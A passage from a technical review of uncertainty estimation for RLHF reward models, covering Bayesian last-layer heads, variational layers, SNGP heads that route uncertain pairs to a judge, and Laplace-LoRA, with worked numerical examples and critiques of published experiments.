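and each new comparison only adds one term to it. *RewardUQ* adopts the same shortcut.

In the example, V is diag(101, 1), and the standard deviation along the first feature falls from 0.22 to 0.10. Since w is at most 1/4, the shortcut understates the standard deviation by a factor of at least 2 wherever the data dominate the prior. The factor also depends on how lopsided the comparisons are, as the table shows for 100 comparisons at four values of the fitted reward gap.

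| Fitted gap | Preference probability | w | Standard deviation with weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 72% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

When one response almost always wins, the labels show that the reward gap is large but provide little information about its size. The unweighted matrix counts such a comparison as fully informative, so it gives small error bars to the features that decided the training comparisons most reliably. Optimising a policy against the reward model is likely to exaggerate those features. The error in the standard deviations varies from a factor of 2 to nearly 8, so multiplying them all by a constant can't correct it.

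Das and colleagues note that their theoretical guarantee still holds after the substitution. The guarantee already contains the factor √κ, where κ is the largest value of 1/w for any pair of responses. If gaps can reach 5, κ is about 150, so the guarantee holds even if the standard deviations are wrong by a factor of 12. That error is acceptable for their purpose because they use the uncertainty only to rank pairs for labelling.

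Ranking comparisons by uncertainty seems to help. In Das and colleagues' first experiment, a GPT-2 model learned to prefer positive film reviews, with labels from a sentiment classifier. A reward model trained on the most uncertain 5% of 5,000 comparisons was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. They then trained a policy on each method's reward model, using 10% of the data for active selection and 40% for random selection. The active-selection policy won 60% of the matchups between the two. A second experiment, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and Anthropic's dialogue data, also produced a 60% win rate, but they had deliberately filled that training set with hard pairs, where they expected random selection to do worse.

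A penalty on uncertain rewards depends on the size of the standard deviation as well as the ranking. Dropping the weights would save only a fraction of a second when fitting a head once to 62,000 stored feature differences, so there is little reason to do it.

### Choosing comparisons with a small head

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) computed the exact curvature for the head of a reward model and used the posterior to choose which responses to compare. They built both the policy and the reward model from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The reward model's head has about 512 weights, so the curvature matrix H has only about 262,000 entries.

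For each prompt, the policy generated several responses. The system used Thompson sampling to pick the first response, drawing a sample from the posterior over rewards and taking the response with the highest sampled reward. It then chose a rival using a mixture of two scores, one higher for responses likely to win and the other higher for responses whose chance of losing to the first was most uncertain. A coefficient α set the balance, from 0 for uncertainty alone to 1 for the likelihood of winning alone. PairRM, an existing preference model, labeled the pairs in place of people, and the system trained the reward model on new labels after every 200 comparisons. The baseline chose its pairs at random.

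With 1,400 comparisons, the best setting, α = 0.5, reached an average test accuracy of 59.7% over three runs, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. The standard deviations across runs were 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points, respectively. Every other value of α tested also beat random pairs, with accuracies from 57.7% to 59.6%. With 3,500 comparisons, a single run gave 63.5% for α = 1, 58.7% for α = 0 and 54.9% for random pairs.

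These results are weak evidence that the variance estimate is useful. The best result in the larger experiment came from the setting that used the posterior to choose the first response, through Thompson sampling, but ignored the variance when choosing the rival. Cercola and colleagues attribute the shift to the reward model having less uncertainty left to explore. But the baseline didn't favour strong responses, so part of the gain may come from comparing better responses, which an ordinary reward model could also select. A control that picked the highest-scoring responses without a posterior would have separated this effect from any benefit of the posterior.

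Cercola and colleagues describe the backbone as frozen, but in the language-model experiment they also departed from the procedure above by training its last two layers, about 6 million parameters. The posterior covers fewer than one in ten thousand of these parameters, and every update to the two layers changes the features used to build H. They measured only the reward model's accuracy, so the experiment provides no evidence about calibration or overoptimisation.

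A separate test compared the method with a preference GP on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem. In ten dimensions, the GP ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the last-layer method completed all 4,000. A kernel matrix for the 1,300 points in 650 comparisons takes about 14 MB, and the machine had 13 GB of memory, so the failure was probably due more to the implementation than to the size limit of exact GPs.

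### Training the features and the posterior together

The Laplace method first finds the best weights and then measures the uncertainty around them. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) instead learns a Gaussian N(θ̄, S) over the head's weights during training, with mean θ̄ and covariance S, by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. The method can also train the backbone at the same time.

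They derive bounds for regression and classification but not for preferences, though the same argument carries over. For a comparison with feature difference Δ, let m = θ̄ᵀΔ be the mean reward difference and s² = ΔᵀSΔ its variance. Averaging the log-likelihood over the Gaussian has no closed form, but Jensen's inequality shows that the average is at least log σ(m − s²/2). Training then maximises

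Σ log σ(m − s²/2) − KL(N(θ̄, S) ‖ N(0, λ⁻¹I)).

The first term favours a small variance. The second term prevents the covariance from shrinking to zero, because the divergence from the prior would then grow without limit. Each step needs only a mini-batch and a single pass through the network, with no sampling. The head's resource use grows with d², as in the Laplace method.

The convenience has a price, because this bound isn't tight. Setting the gradient with respect to S to zero gives

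S⁻¹ = λI + Σ (1 − σ(m − s²/2))·ΔΔᵀ.

If annotators choose each response as often as the model predicts and s² is small, the average weight in this sum is 2w, twice the Laplace weight. In the example, the first entry of S⁻¹ is 41, and the standard deviation is 0.16 instead of 0.22. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that their classification bound is loose and cite tighter ones, which they left out for simplicity.

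Their main classification tests use images. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between a network's predicted probability of being right and how often it is right, so lower is better. The last column shows how well each network's confidence separates familiar images from photographs of house numbers. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 | Detection of unfamiliar images, CIFAR-100 |
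|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.107 | 0.799 |
| Variational last layer | 0.022 | 0.040 | 0.849 |
| Variational last layer, frozen features | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.843 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.834 |
| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.846 |
| Ensemble | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.812 |

Last-layer Laplace had the lowest calibration error on the dataset with ten classes and the highest on the one with a hundred classes, where it did worse than the ordinary network. The variational layer's calibration varied less between the two datasets, but its error was higher than SNGP's on both. The differences in detection among these three methods are within the reported error. Freezing the features made the variational layer only slightly worse, which is encouraging for reward models, where retraining the backbone takes the most compute.

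In the closest test to reward modelling, Harrison and colleagues trained heads on frozen features from the language model OPT-175B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using between 10 and 25,000 training reviews. At the smaller sizes, the variational heads had lower calibration error and higher likelihood on test data than an ordinary small network on the same features. The test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, so the result doesn't cover the unfamiliar text that a policy produces under optimisation. Evidence from reward models themselves is still missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the variational layer among its baselines, but its results table has no row for it.

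### Errors the features cannot express

All these posteriors describe uncertainty about θ and treat the features as given. Suppose the true reward is θ*ᵀz + g(x, y), where g depends on something the features don't capture, such as whether a citation exists. Two answers that differ only in that respect have the same z, so the head gives them equal rewards and the variance of the reward difference is zero. Increasing the number of comparisons in the example from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation along the first feature to 0.02, but the error from g stays the same size. The posterior is then narrow around the best linear fit, which may be far from the true reward.

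*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) makes a related criticism of variational last layers. It argues that a classifier with such a layer can represent uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the learned features, and cannot properly predict uncertainty where data are sparse. The same criticism applies to the Laplace version, since both use a Gaussian over the weights of a linear head.

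Lorsung shows that a Bayesian last layer can understate uncertainty even when inference in that layer is exact. He fitted networks to simple curves with a gap in the training data, then performed Bayesian linear regression on the learned features. A GP gives wide error bars inside the gap, but the networks often gave narrow ones, and the results varied with the random initialisation. Ordinary training favours features that fit the observed points and does nothing to preserve features that would let plausible functions differ between those points. Without those features, no posterior over the last layer can recover the disagreement between the functions.

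His remedy is to train several linear heads on the shared features, with a penalty that encourages them to extrapolate differently. He then discards these heads and fits the Bayesian one. On a cubic curve with a gap in the training data, the resulting error bars were close to a GP's. The experiments use small regression problems, and applying the method to a frozen language model would require unfreezing the backbone and training it.

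In reward models, the problem appears as a strong dependence on the backbone. *RewardUQ*'s Bayesian linear head achieved the best score in most settings, but like the other methods on frozen features, it relied on a backbone already trained on preferences. Such training can cause feature collapse, in which different responses get nearly identical features. The posterior also omits any uncertainty left over from that earlier training. For example, if the backbone was trained on 26 million comparisons and the head on 62,000, H reflects only the 62,000.

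A builder with a gold model can test whether the features are the limiting factor. Doubling the number of comparisons should reduce the posterior standard deviation by about 30% wherever the data dominate the prior. If the error in predicted reward differences on held-out responses hardly falls, after adjusting for the gold model's different scale, more labels for the head won't fix the error. The builder then needs different features or a method that also represents uncertainty in the backbone.

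## Adding a distance-aware Gaussian process head

A Gaussian process (GP) on the last layer is useful only if the backbone maps unfamiliar text far from familiar text. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to encourage this separation during training. Xu and colleagues put an SNGP head on an 8-billion-parameter preference model and used its variance to decide which comparisons to send to a stronger judge.

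### Feature collapse

Preference training pushes a backbone to separate better responses from worse ones and does nothing to preserve other differences. If annotators always choose the politer answer, a backbone that keeps only politeness fits the data perfectly, but it gives polite nonsense almost the same features as a polite, useful answer. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this failure, feature collapse, as mapping out-of-distribution inputs to regions of feature space that training inputs occupy.

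Suppose a GP has a squared-exponential kernel with prior variance 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and one training response. If the nonsense lies three length scales from that response, its posterior variance is 1.00. If collapse brings it to within a tenth of a length scale, the variance is 0.10, as low as for a near copy of the training response.

### Bounding how much the layers stretch and shrink

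SNGP comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They want a feature map h that satisfies

L₁·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·‖x − x′‖

for some positive L₁ and L₂. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops trivial changes in the input from moving the features a long way.

Residual connections make such bounds possible. A block with a residual connection outputs x + g(x), its input plus a learned change. If g multiplies distances by at most α, where α < 1, then by the triangle inequality the block multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Over L blocks, the limits become (1 − α)^L and (1 + α)^L.

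To keep α small, the method controls the spectral norm of the weight matrices. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines the spectral norm as a matrix's largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At each training step, the algorithm estimates this norm by power iteration, multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. If the estimate exceeds a limit c, the algorithm scales the whole matrix down until its norm equals c. With c = 0.95, a matrix with singular values 3 and 0.5 ends up with 0.95 and 0.16. Spectral normalisation alone therefore doesn't prevent collapse, since it makes the weak direction even weaker. The residual connection protects against collapse by carrying the input past the layer unchanged.

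The guarantee is very loose for a deep network. With 32 blocks and α = 0.5, distances can shrink by a factor of four billion or grow by a factor of 430,000. At α = 1, the lower bound is zero. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) observes that most work of this kind gets better results with constants above 1, where the guarantee no longer holds. Liu and colleagues set c = 6 for their image network because tight limits push each block towards copying its input and reduce accuracy. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) points out that SNGP does not bound batch normalisation layers, although they also rescale features.

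### A Gaussian process built from cosines

The SNGP head applies random Fourier features to the backbone's final vector h and takes a weighted sum:

φ(h) = √(2σ²/D) · cos(Wh + b)

g(h) = φ(h)ᵀβ

The entries of W are independent standard normal numbers, b contains random phases between 0 and 2π, and β trains together with the backbone.

These features approximate a kernel because the product of two cosines equals half the cosine of their difference plus half the cosine of their sum. The random phases make the sum terms average to zero. Averaging cos(wᵀ(h − h′)) over normally distributed w gives exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), so φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) approximates the squared-exponential kernel with prior variance σ² and a length scale of 1. Dividing W by ℓ sets the length scale to ℓ. With σ = 1 and 4,096 features, the typical error in the kernel value of two distant inputs is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

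The posterior over β is the same Laplace approximation as for a linear head, with φ in place of the raw features and τ as the prior precision:

Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)·φᵢφᵢᵀ

v = φ(h)ᵀ Σ φ(h)

Here pᵢ is the fitted probability for training example i, and v is the variance of g. The features change while the backbone trains, so the sum has to use the final features, which takes an extra pass over the data. The 2020 paper also offers a running average over minibatches. Under the paper's formula, that average converges to the information in one minibatch rather than the whole dataset, so the variances don't shrink as the dataset grows. Anyone who wants variances on a meaningful scale should make the extra pass.

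The model finally combines the mean and variance into a scaled logit,

g / √(1 + γv).

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give π/8 as the usual value of γ. With this value, the sigmoid of the scaled logit is close to the average of σ(z) over z ~ N(g, v). As v grows, the probability moves towards 50%. They justify this with a worst-case argument that if the labels outside the training domain could be the most damaging ones possible, a uniform prediction is best there. This assumption is cautious, because a model may judge many unfamiliar responses correctly.

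Gillis and Trappenberg class SNGP as a last-layer method. Like the linear head, it treats the backbone's weights as known.

### An SNGP head on a preference model

Xu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose final vectors have 4,096 entries, and gave the head 4,096 random features. They trained on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, multiplying each pair's loss by the annotators' 1-to-3 rating of preference strength. They updated every weight except W and b for two epochs, then froze all weights and computed the covariance in a third pass. The model takes both responses as input together, so g estimates a reward difference directly.

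Their measure of uncertainty is the denominator of the scaled logit,

u = √(1 + 10·v).

The value γ = 10 is about 25 times the usual π/8, so the output no longer approximates an average over the Gaussian. For g = 1 and v = 0.07, the preference probability is 73% with γ = π/8 and 68% with γ = 10. The choice does not affect which pairs rank as most uncertain, because u rises with v for any positive γ. A smaller error is that the covariance formula omits the strength ratings. A pair that counted three times in the loss therefore counts only once in the precision, which makes the variances somewhat too large.

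Adding the GP head seems to reduce accuracy slightly. On RewardBench, the SNGP model scored 87.3%, compared with 87.7% for the same model with a linear head. On RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons in which style often favours the wrong answer, the SNGP model scored 68.0% and the linear-head model 68.7%. Xu and colleagues call the two models comparable, which is fair for differences this small. But they tried three learning rates on both models, and the linear head scored higher at all three, both on RewardBench (by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points) and on the 352 validation pairs.

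### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge

Xu and colleagues used the variance to decide which pairs to send to a slow but accurate judge. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning about two responses before naming a winner or a tie. When it judged every pair, it scored 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench. They kept the preference model's answer when u was at or below a threshold and otherwise used the judge's. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

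Solving the formula for v gives v = (u² − 1)/10, so a threshold of 1.45 corresponds to a variance of 0.11 and a threshold of 1.30 to 0.07. In the table, accuracies are percentages, and each share is the proportion of pairs that went to the judge.

| Threshold | v | RewardBench share | By uncertainty | At random | RM-Bench share | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 0.110 | 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 | 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 |
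| 1.40 | 0.096 | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 1.35 | 0.082 | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 1.30 | 0.069 | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |

Routing by uncertainty was better at every threshold. At the lowest, it closed 86% of the gap between the preference model and the judge on RewardBench and 69% of the gap on RM-Bench, with fewer than half the calls.

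Between the first and last rows, the threshold, expressed as a standard deviation of g, falls only from 0.33 to 0.26, while the share of pairs sent to the judge rises more than twentyfold. A slight change in the scale of the variances after retraining could therefore multiply the number of judge calls. Setting the threshold at a quantile of u on recent data avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar, adjusting the threshold during training to stay within the judge's request limit.

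The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, the preference model alone took 107 seconds on four A100 processors, and judging every pair took 1,113 seconds. Judging the most uncertain 42.5% took 609 seconds in total, compared with 541 for a random 42.5%. On RM-Bench, selecting pairs by uncertainty took 3,007 seconds at the lowest threshold, compared with 2,615 for random selection and 5,642 for judging every pair. Selecting by uncertainty still gave better results when compared at equal time, which is fairer than comparing at equal numbers of calls. On RewardBench, judging the most uncertain 24.1% took 540 seconds and reached 90.6%, while judging the random 42.5% took 541 seconds and reached 89.1%.

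It's less clear what the variance detected. Most of the improvement on RM-Bench came from mathematics, where accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5%, and code, where it rose from 54.2% to 78.3%. Accuracy rose by only 6 points in chat and 1.5 in safety. Based on the scores for each subject, sending all mathematics and code questions to the judge, and no others, would give about 85% accuracy. This would need more judge calls but no GP. Random routing within each subject would have been a better control.

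Some of the results suggest that u distinguishes between pairs on the same subject. On RewardBench's chat questions, the preference model scored 95.8% alone and the judge 95.5%, but routing by uncertainty scored 98.3%. Sorting by topic can't produce that gain, because a random mixture of the two would score about the same as either alone. On the safety questions, routing by uncertainty scored 90.0%, lower than the 91.6% for random routing.

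A second missing control is the size of the predicted reward difference. Any preference model can flag pairs it scores as nearly equal without estimating variance. Xu and colleagues argue that such pairs may be genuinely even, in which case a judge can't help, but they didn't run the comparison. They did find a gap in average u between the benchmarks and HelpSteer2 when they grouped pairs by predicted difference, so u doesn't depend only on that difference. The study also doesn't include an ensemble, a linear Bayesian head or any other estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It shows that this variance beats random selection, which is a weak baseline.

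### Effects on the trained policy

Xu and colleagues then used the router in reinforcement learning. They trained the policy, also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for one pass over 19,456 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with four responses to each. The preference model scored every pair of responses to the same prompt, and the judge's verdicts replaced the scores of uncertain pairs. Each verdict became a reward difference of 2, 0 or −2, regardless of how much the two responses differed in quality.

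Three benchmarks measured the finished policies. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 report how often a judge model prefers a policy's answers to those of a version of GPT-4, and AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for length. MT-Bench gives scores from 1 to 10.

| Share judged | Selection | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| None | – | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
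| 6.6% | Uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| 6.4% | Random | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| 9.0% | Uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| 9.3% | Random | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| 18.3% | Uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| 17.5% | Random | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Selecting by uncertainty beat selecting at random in eight of the nine comparisons, but the margins are small. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points in each direction, which is more than most of the differences, and they don't account for variation between training runs. Replacing a random 6.4% of the scores with those of a much more accurate judge appeared to lower the Arena-Hard result by 1.6 points. The drop may be noise, or the judge's three-valued scores may mix poorly with the model's finer-grained ones.

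The experiment provides little evidence about overoptimisation. Xu and colleagues measured the policies only after training, so they could not plot proxy and gold reward over the course of training to see whether the learned reward had begun to diverge from true quality. A single pass over fewer than 20,000 prompts may also be too short for a decline in gold reward to appear.

### Testing the claim of distance awareness

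SNGP's theory requires a bound on every residual block. Xu and colleagues normalised only the linear layer in the last of Llama's 32 blocks, with the limit α set to 1. The other 31 blocks could collapse distances, and even bounding all 32 at α = 1 would not rule this out, because the lower limit on distances would then be zero.

They took this choice from the implementation of SNGP for BERT. In 2020, Liu and colleagues left BERT's transformer layers unconstrained because they found that pretraining on masked words already preserved distances well and that further constraints could do harm. They normalised only the pooler, a small dense layer that processes the vector of a special classification token. The pooler has no residual connection, so the argument for a lower bound doesn't apply to it.

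Another difficulty is that Xu and colleagues' head uses only the vector at the last token. A chat template normally ends every input with the same marker, so the residual path at that position starts from the same embedding whatever the responses contain, and all the information about them arrives through the learned changes. Even if the model preserved distances over the whole sequence, two different sequences could still produce the same final vector.

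It is also unclear which distances the network should preserve. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the bounds refer to a fixed distance measure, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. In a language model, the natural starting point is the distance between token embeddings. Like similarity of spelling, this distance is a poor guide to similarity of meaning, so a backbone has to distort it to represent meaning.

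The theory therefore doesn't explain what SNGP does in a transformer, so the case for using it there rests on experiments. Liu and colleagues trained BERT classifiers to sort short chatbot requests into 150 categories, then measured how well each classifier's uncertainty identified requests that fit none of the categories. The table uses the same measures as the earlier image tests of last-layer methods.

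| Network | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection of unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 |
| GP head only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 |

Each change alone made calibration worse, but together they improved it. SNGP also matched the ensemble's detection performance while taking 17 milliseconds per sentence, compared with the ensemble's 84.

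The image experiments are a reason to be cautious about this result. On CIFAR-100, adding spectral normalisation to the GP head cut the calibration error from 0.064 to 0.025 in the 2020 paper, but only from 0.034 to 0.030 in the 2022 paper, which is within the reported variation. The GP head alone was better calibrated in the 2022 paper, so normalisation had little left to improve. The BERT figures are identical in both papers, so the large benefit in the table may reflect the earlier set-up. The requests were also at most 32 tokens long, far shorter than the text a reward model has to score.

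Xu and colleagues drew W from a standard normal distribution, which fixes the kernel's length scale at 1, for vectors with 4,096 entries. If the average squared entry is 1, each vector has a length of about 64, and two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are about 9 units apart. Their kernel value is then about 10⁻¹⁸, so the GP would treat them as unrelated.

The reported uncertainties suggest that fine-tuning moved the vectors much closer together than that. If the code follows the printed formulas, a pair would have v = 1/τ = 1,000 and u = 100 with no training data. The random features can't reproduce these values because the 13,532 training inputs, counting both orders of each pair, constrain all 4,096 output weights. But u would still be nearly 5 if every input were unrelated to every other, and 98% of the pairs in both benchmarks had a u of 1.45 or less. The backbone may have adapted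 its scale to the kernel, or it may have collapsed features that ought to differ. The published results can't distinguish the two.

A builder can check whether spectral normalisation helps by training the same model without it. Scoring shuffled sentences, repeated phrases and text in languages missing from the training data shows whether the uncertainty u rises where it should. A good first test is the looping answer about "quality and quality" that an ordinary reward model scored too highly. If its uncertainty is no higher than that of a normal answer, the head is measuring distance in a feature space that no longer separates the two.

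## Applying a Laplace approximation to LoRA weights

A posterior over only the head's weights gives two responses the same reward whenever their final features match, even if the backbone processed them differently. Laplace-LoRA extends the posterior to the backbone's adapters, the thin matrices A and B that LoRA trains. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues developed it for question answering in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), and most of the same team later applied it to reward models.

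### From trained adapters to a variance

The developer trains the reward model with LoRA in the usual way and calls the resulting adapter weights θ̂. For each response y, J(y) is the gradient of its reward with respect to those weights, a row vector with one entry per weight. Near θ̂, the reward is roughly linear in the weights:

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ̂(x, y) + J(y)(θ − θ̂).

This has the same form as a linear head, with the gradient J(y) in place of the feature vector. Let Dᵢ = J(y⁺) − J(y⁻) for comparison i, and let wᵢ be the slope of the sigmoid at its fitted reward gap, as before. The curvature and the posterior covariance are

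F = Σᵢ wᵢ·DᵢᵀDᵢ and Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹,

where λ is the prior precision. The reward of a response then has variance J(y)ΣJ(y)ᵀ. In their reward-model paper, Yang and colleagues use this variance for each response separately, so it includes the arbitrary reward level of the prompt. Replacing J(y) with J(y) − J(y′) gives the variance of a reward difference, where the level cancels.

The mean of the distribution is r_θ̂(x, y), the score that the ordinary reward model gives. Averaging a preference probability over the Gaussian moves the probability towards 50% but never past it, so the same response in each pair is still preferred. The variance changes which response wins only if the system uses it separately, for instance by subtracting a variance-based penalty from the score.

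A small example shows why the method linearises the network instead of running it with sampled weights. Suppose A and B each contain one number, a and b, both trained to 1, so that the reward is b·a·t for a feature t. As in the linear-head example, there are 100 comparisons, the two responses in each differ by 1 in t, w is about 0.2 for each comparison, and λ = 1. The posterior variance is 1/41 in the direction where a and b rise together and 1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Since J = (t, t), the second direction adds nothing to the reward's variance under linearisation, and the standard deviation is √(2/41) ≈ 0.22 per unit of t, as for the linear head. With sampled weights, however, the covariance of a and b is −0.49, so b·a averages 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, which would roughly halve every reward on average.

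### Storing the curvature

Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks, and its query and value projections are 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. Rank-8 adapters on both projections add 64 pairs of thin matrices with 4.2 million weights in total. Yang and colleagues also adapted the output layer and report roughly 6 million weights in total, although the matrix sizes imply about 4.5 million. A reward model replaces the output layer with a scalar head.

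A full covariance matrix over 4.2 million weights would need 70 terabytes, and factorising it on the processor assumed earlier would take four weeks. The method therefore leaves out the covariance between thin matrices and compresses each remaining block with Kronecker factoring. When a layer receives an input vector h and the reward has gradient g with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weight matrix is the outer product ghᵀ. Its contribution to the curvature is (hhᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ), where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. Kronecker factoring averages hhᵀ and ggᵀ separately and stores only the two averages.

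For a thin matrix, one average is 8 by 8 and the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the frozen weight matrix. Yang and colleagues keep only a rank-10 version of the larger one. Their algorithm adds one vector at a time, computes a singular value decomposition and keeps the ten directions with the largest singular values, so it never builds the full matrix.

| Form of the curvature | Numbers stored | Memory, single precision |
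|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 18 trillion | 70 TB |
| One block per thin matrix | 137 billion | 550 GB |
| Kronecker factors | 2.1 billion | 8.6 GB |
| Kronecker factors, large one at rank 10 | 5.3 million | 21 MB |

Let S = LLᵀ be the small factor, QQᵀ the rank-10 version of the large one, and G the reward's gradient for one thin matrix, arranged as 4,096 by 8. That matrix contributes

‖G‖²/λ − mᵀM⁻¹m/λ², with m = vec(QᵀGL) and M = I + (LᵀL ⊗ QᵀQ)/λ,

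to the variance, and the contributions of all 128 thin matrices add up. The first term is the prior variance and the second is the part that the data explain. M is only 80 by 80, which makes the calculation cheap, but it also means that the data can reduce the variance in at most 80 of each matrix's 32,768 directions. Across the model, that is 10,240 directions out of 4.2 million. All the others keep the prior variance, even if the training data constrain them. A direction that appears weakly in every example may never be recorded at all, because the algorithm can discard it each time before it accumulates.

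Simpler curvature did not work. With a diagonal approximation, which ignores all covariance between weights, Yang and colleagues found no consistent improvement in calibration.

Preference data add a complication absent from question answering. Under the exact formula, a change to the adapters that raises both rewards in a pair equally has no curvature, because it cancels in Dᵢ. If an implementation averages hhᵀ and ggᵀ over the tokens of each response separately, this cancellation is lost, and the posterior uncertainty about the reward level shrinks even though the comparisons contain no information about it.

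### A Gaussian process built from gradients

In function space, the linearised model is a Gaussian process with mean r_θ̂ and posterior covariance J(y)ΣJ(y′)ᵀ. Before any data, its kernel is

k(y, y′) = J(y)J(y′)ᵀ/λ.

For one adapted weight matrix and one token from each response, the product J(y)J(y′)ᵀ is

(g·g′)(Ah·Ah′) + (Bᵀg·Bᵀg′)(h·h′),

and the full kernel sums this over all adapted matrices and all pairs of tokens. Two responses have strongly correlated rewards if they produce similar activations h in places where the reward responds to changes in a similar way. A linear head's kernel compares only the final feature vectors. If the developer includes the head's weights in the posterior, that comparison becomes one more term in the sum.

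A posterior over the adapters therefore covers errors that a last-layer posterior cannot. Suppose a polite, useful answer and polite nonsense have the same final features but produce different activations in block 10. Their gradients J usually differ, so Laplace-LoRA gives their reward difference a positive variance, because other plausible adapters might have distinguished the two answers.

The variance leaves out uncertainty about the frozen weights and about reward functions that would need changes outside the adapted projections. If no small change to the adapters would make the reward depend on whether a citation exists, the variance also leaves out the reward model's errors on nonexistent citations.

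### The cost of a score

The last-layer methods needed little computation for the variance after the backbone's forward pass, but a Laplace approximation over LoRA weights needs a gradient for every scored response. Llama-2-7B performs about 7 billion multiply-adds per token in the forward pass, and backpropagating through the frozen layers takes about as many again. Computing the variance therefore roughly doubles the arithmetic, regardless of response length. Combining the gradient with the stored factors adds fewer than 50 million multiply-adds per response.

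Memory can be the tighter limit. The backward pass needs the activations of every layer, which ordinary scoring can discard as it goes. The method also needs a separate gradient for each response, whereas standard training code sums gradients over a batch. Computing the covariances between candidates requires all of their gradients, which for 64 candidates take up 1.1 GB, at 17 MB each in single precision.

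Fitting the posterior adds little overhead to training. Yang and colleagues measured an increase of 1% to 4% in memory and 2% to 14% in running time over ordinary LoRA training, even though they computed the curvature ten times and once is enough. These figures don't include prediction. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, measured prediction on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that Laplace-LoRA was slower than plain LoRA and needed far more memory than any other method, with the gap widening as the models grew. Their models chose between several answers, each of which needs its own gradient. A reward model has a single output, so its overhead should be smaller.

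### Calibration in the original experiments

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six sets of multiple-choice or true-or-false common-sense questions. They compared Laplace-LoRA with an average of three LoRA runs, an average of the last three checkpoints of one run, and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages ten predictions made while randomly switching off parts of the adapters. The table gives calibration errors on four of the datasets after 5,000 training steps, with the number of training questions in brackets.

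| Method | Winogrande (640) | Winogrande (2,558) | OpenBookQA (4,957) | BoolQ (9,427) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.312 | 0.230 | 0.161 | 0.040 |
| Dropout | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.150 | 0.041 |
| Three checkpoints | 0.297 | 0.174 | 0.124 | 0.012 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.133 | 0.035 |
| Laplace, output layer only | 0.228 | 0.226 | 0.158 | 0.040 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 0.021 | 0.074 | 0.064 | 0.021 |

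Laplace-LoRA barely changed accuracy but removed most of the overconfidence on the small datasets, where ordinary LoRA was most overconfident. The ensemble helped much less, and dropout hardly helped.

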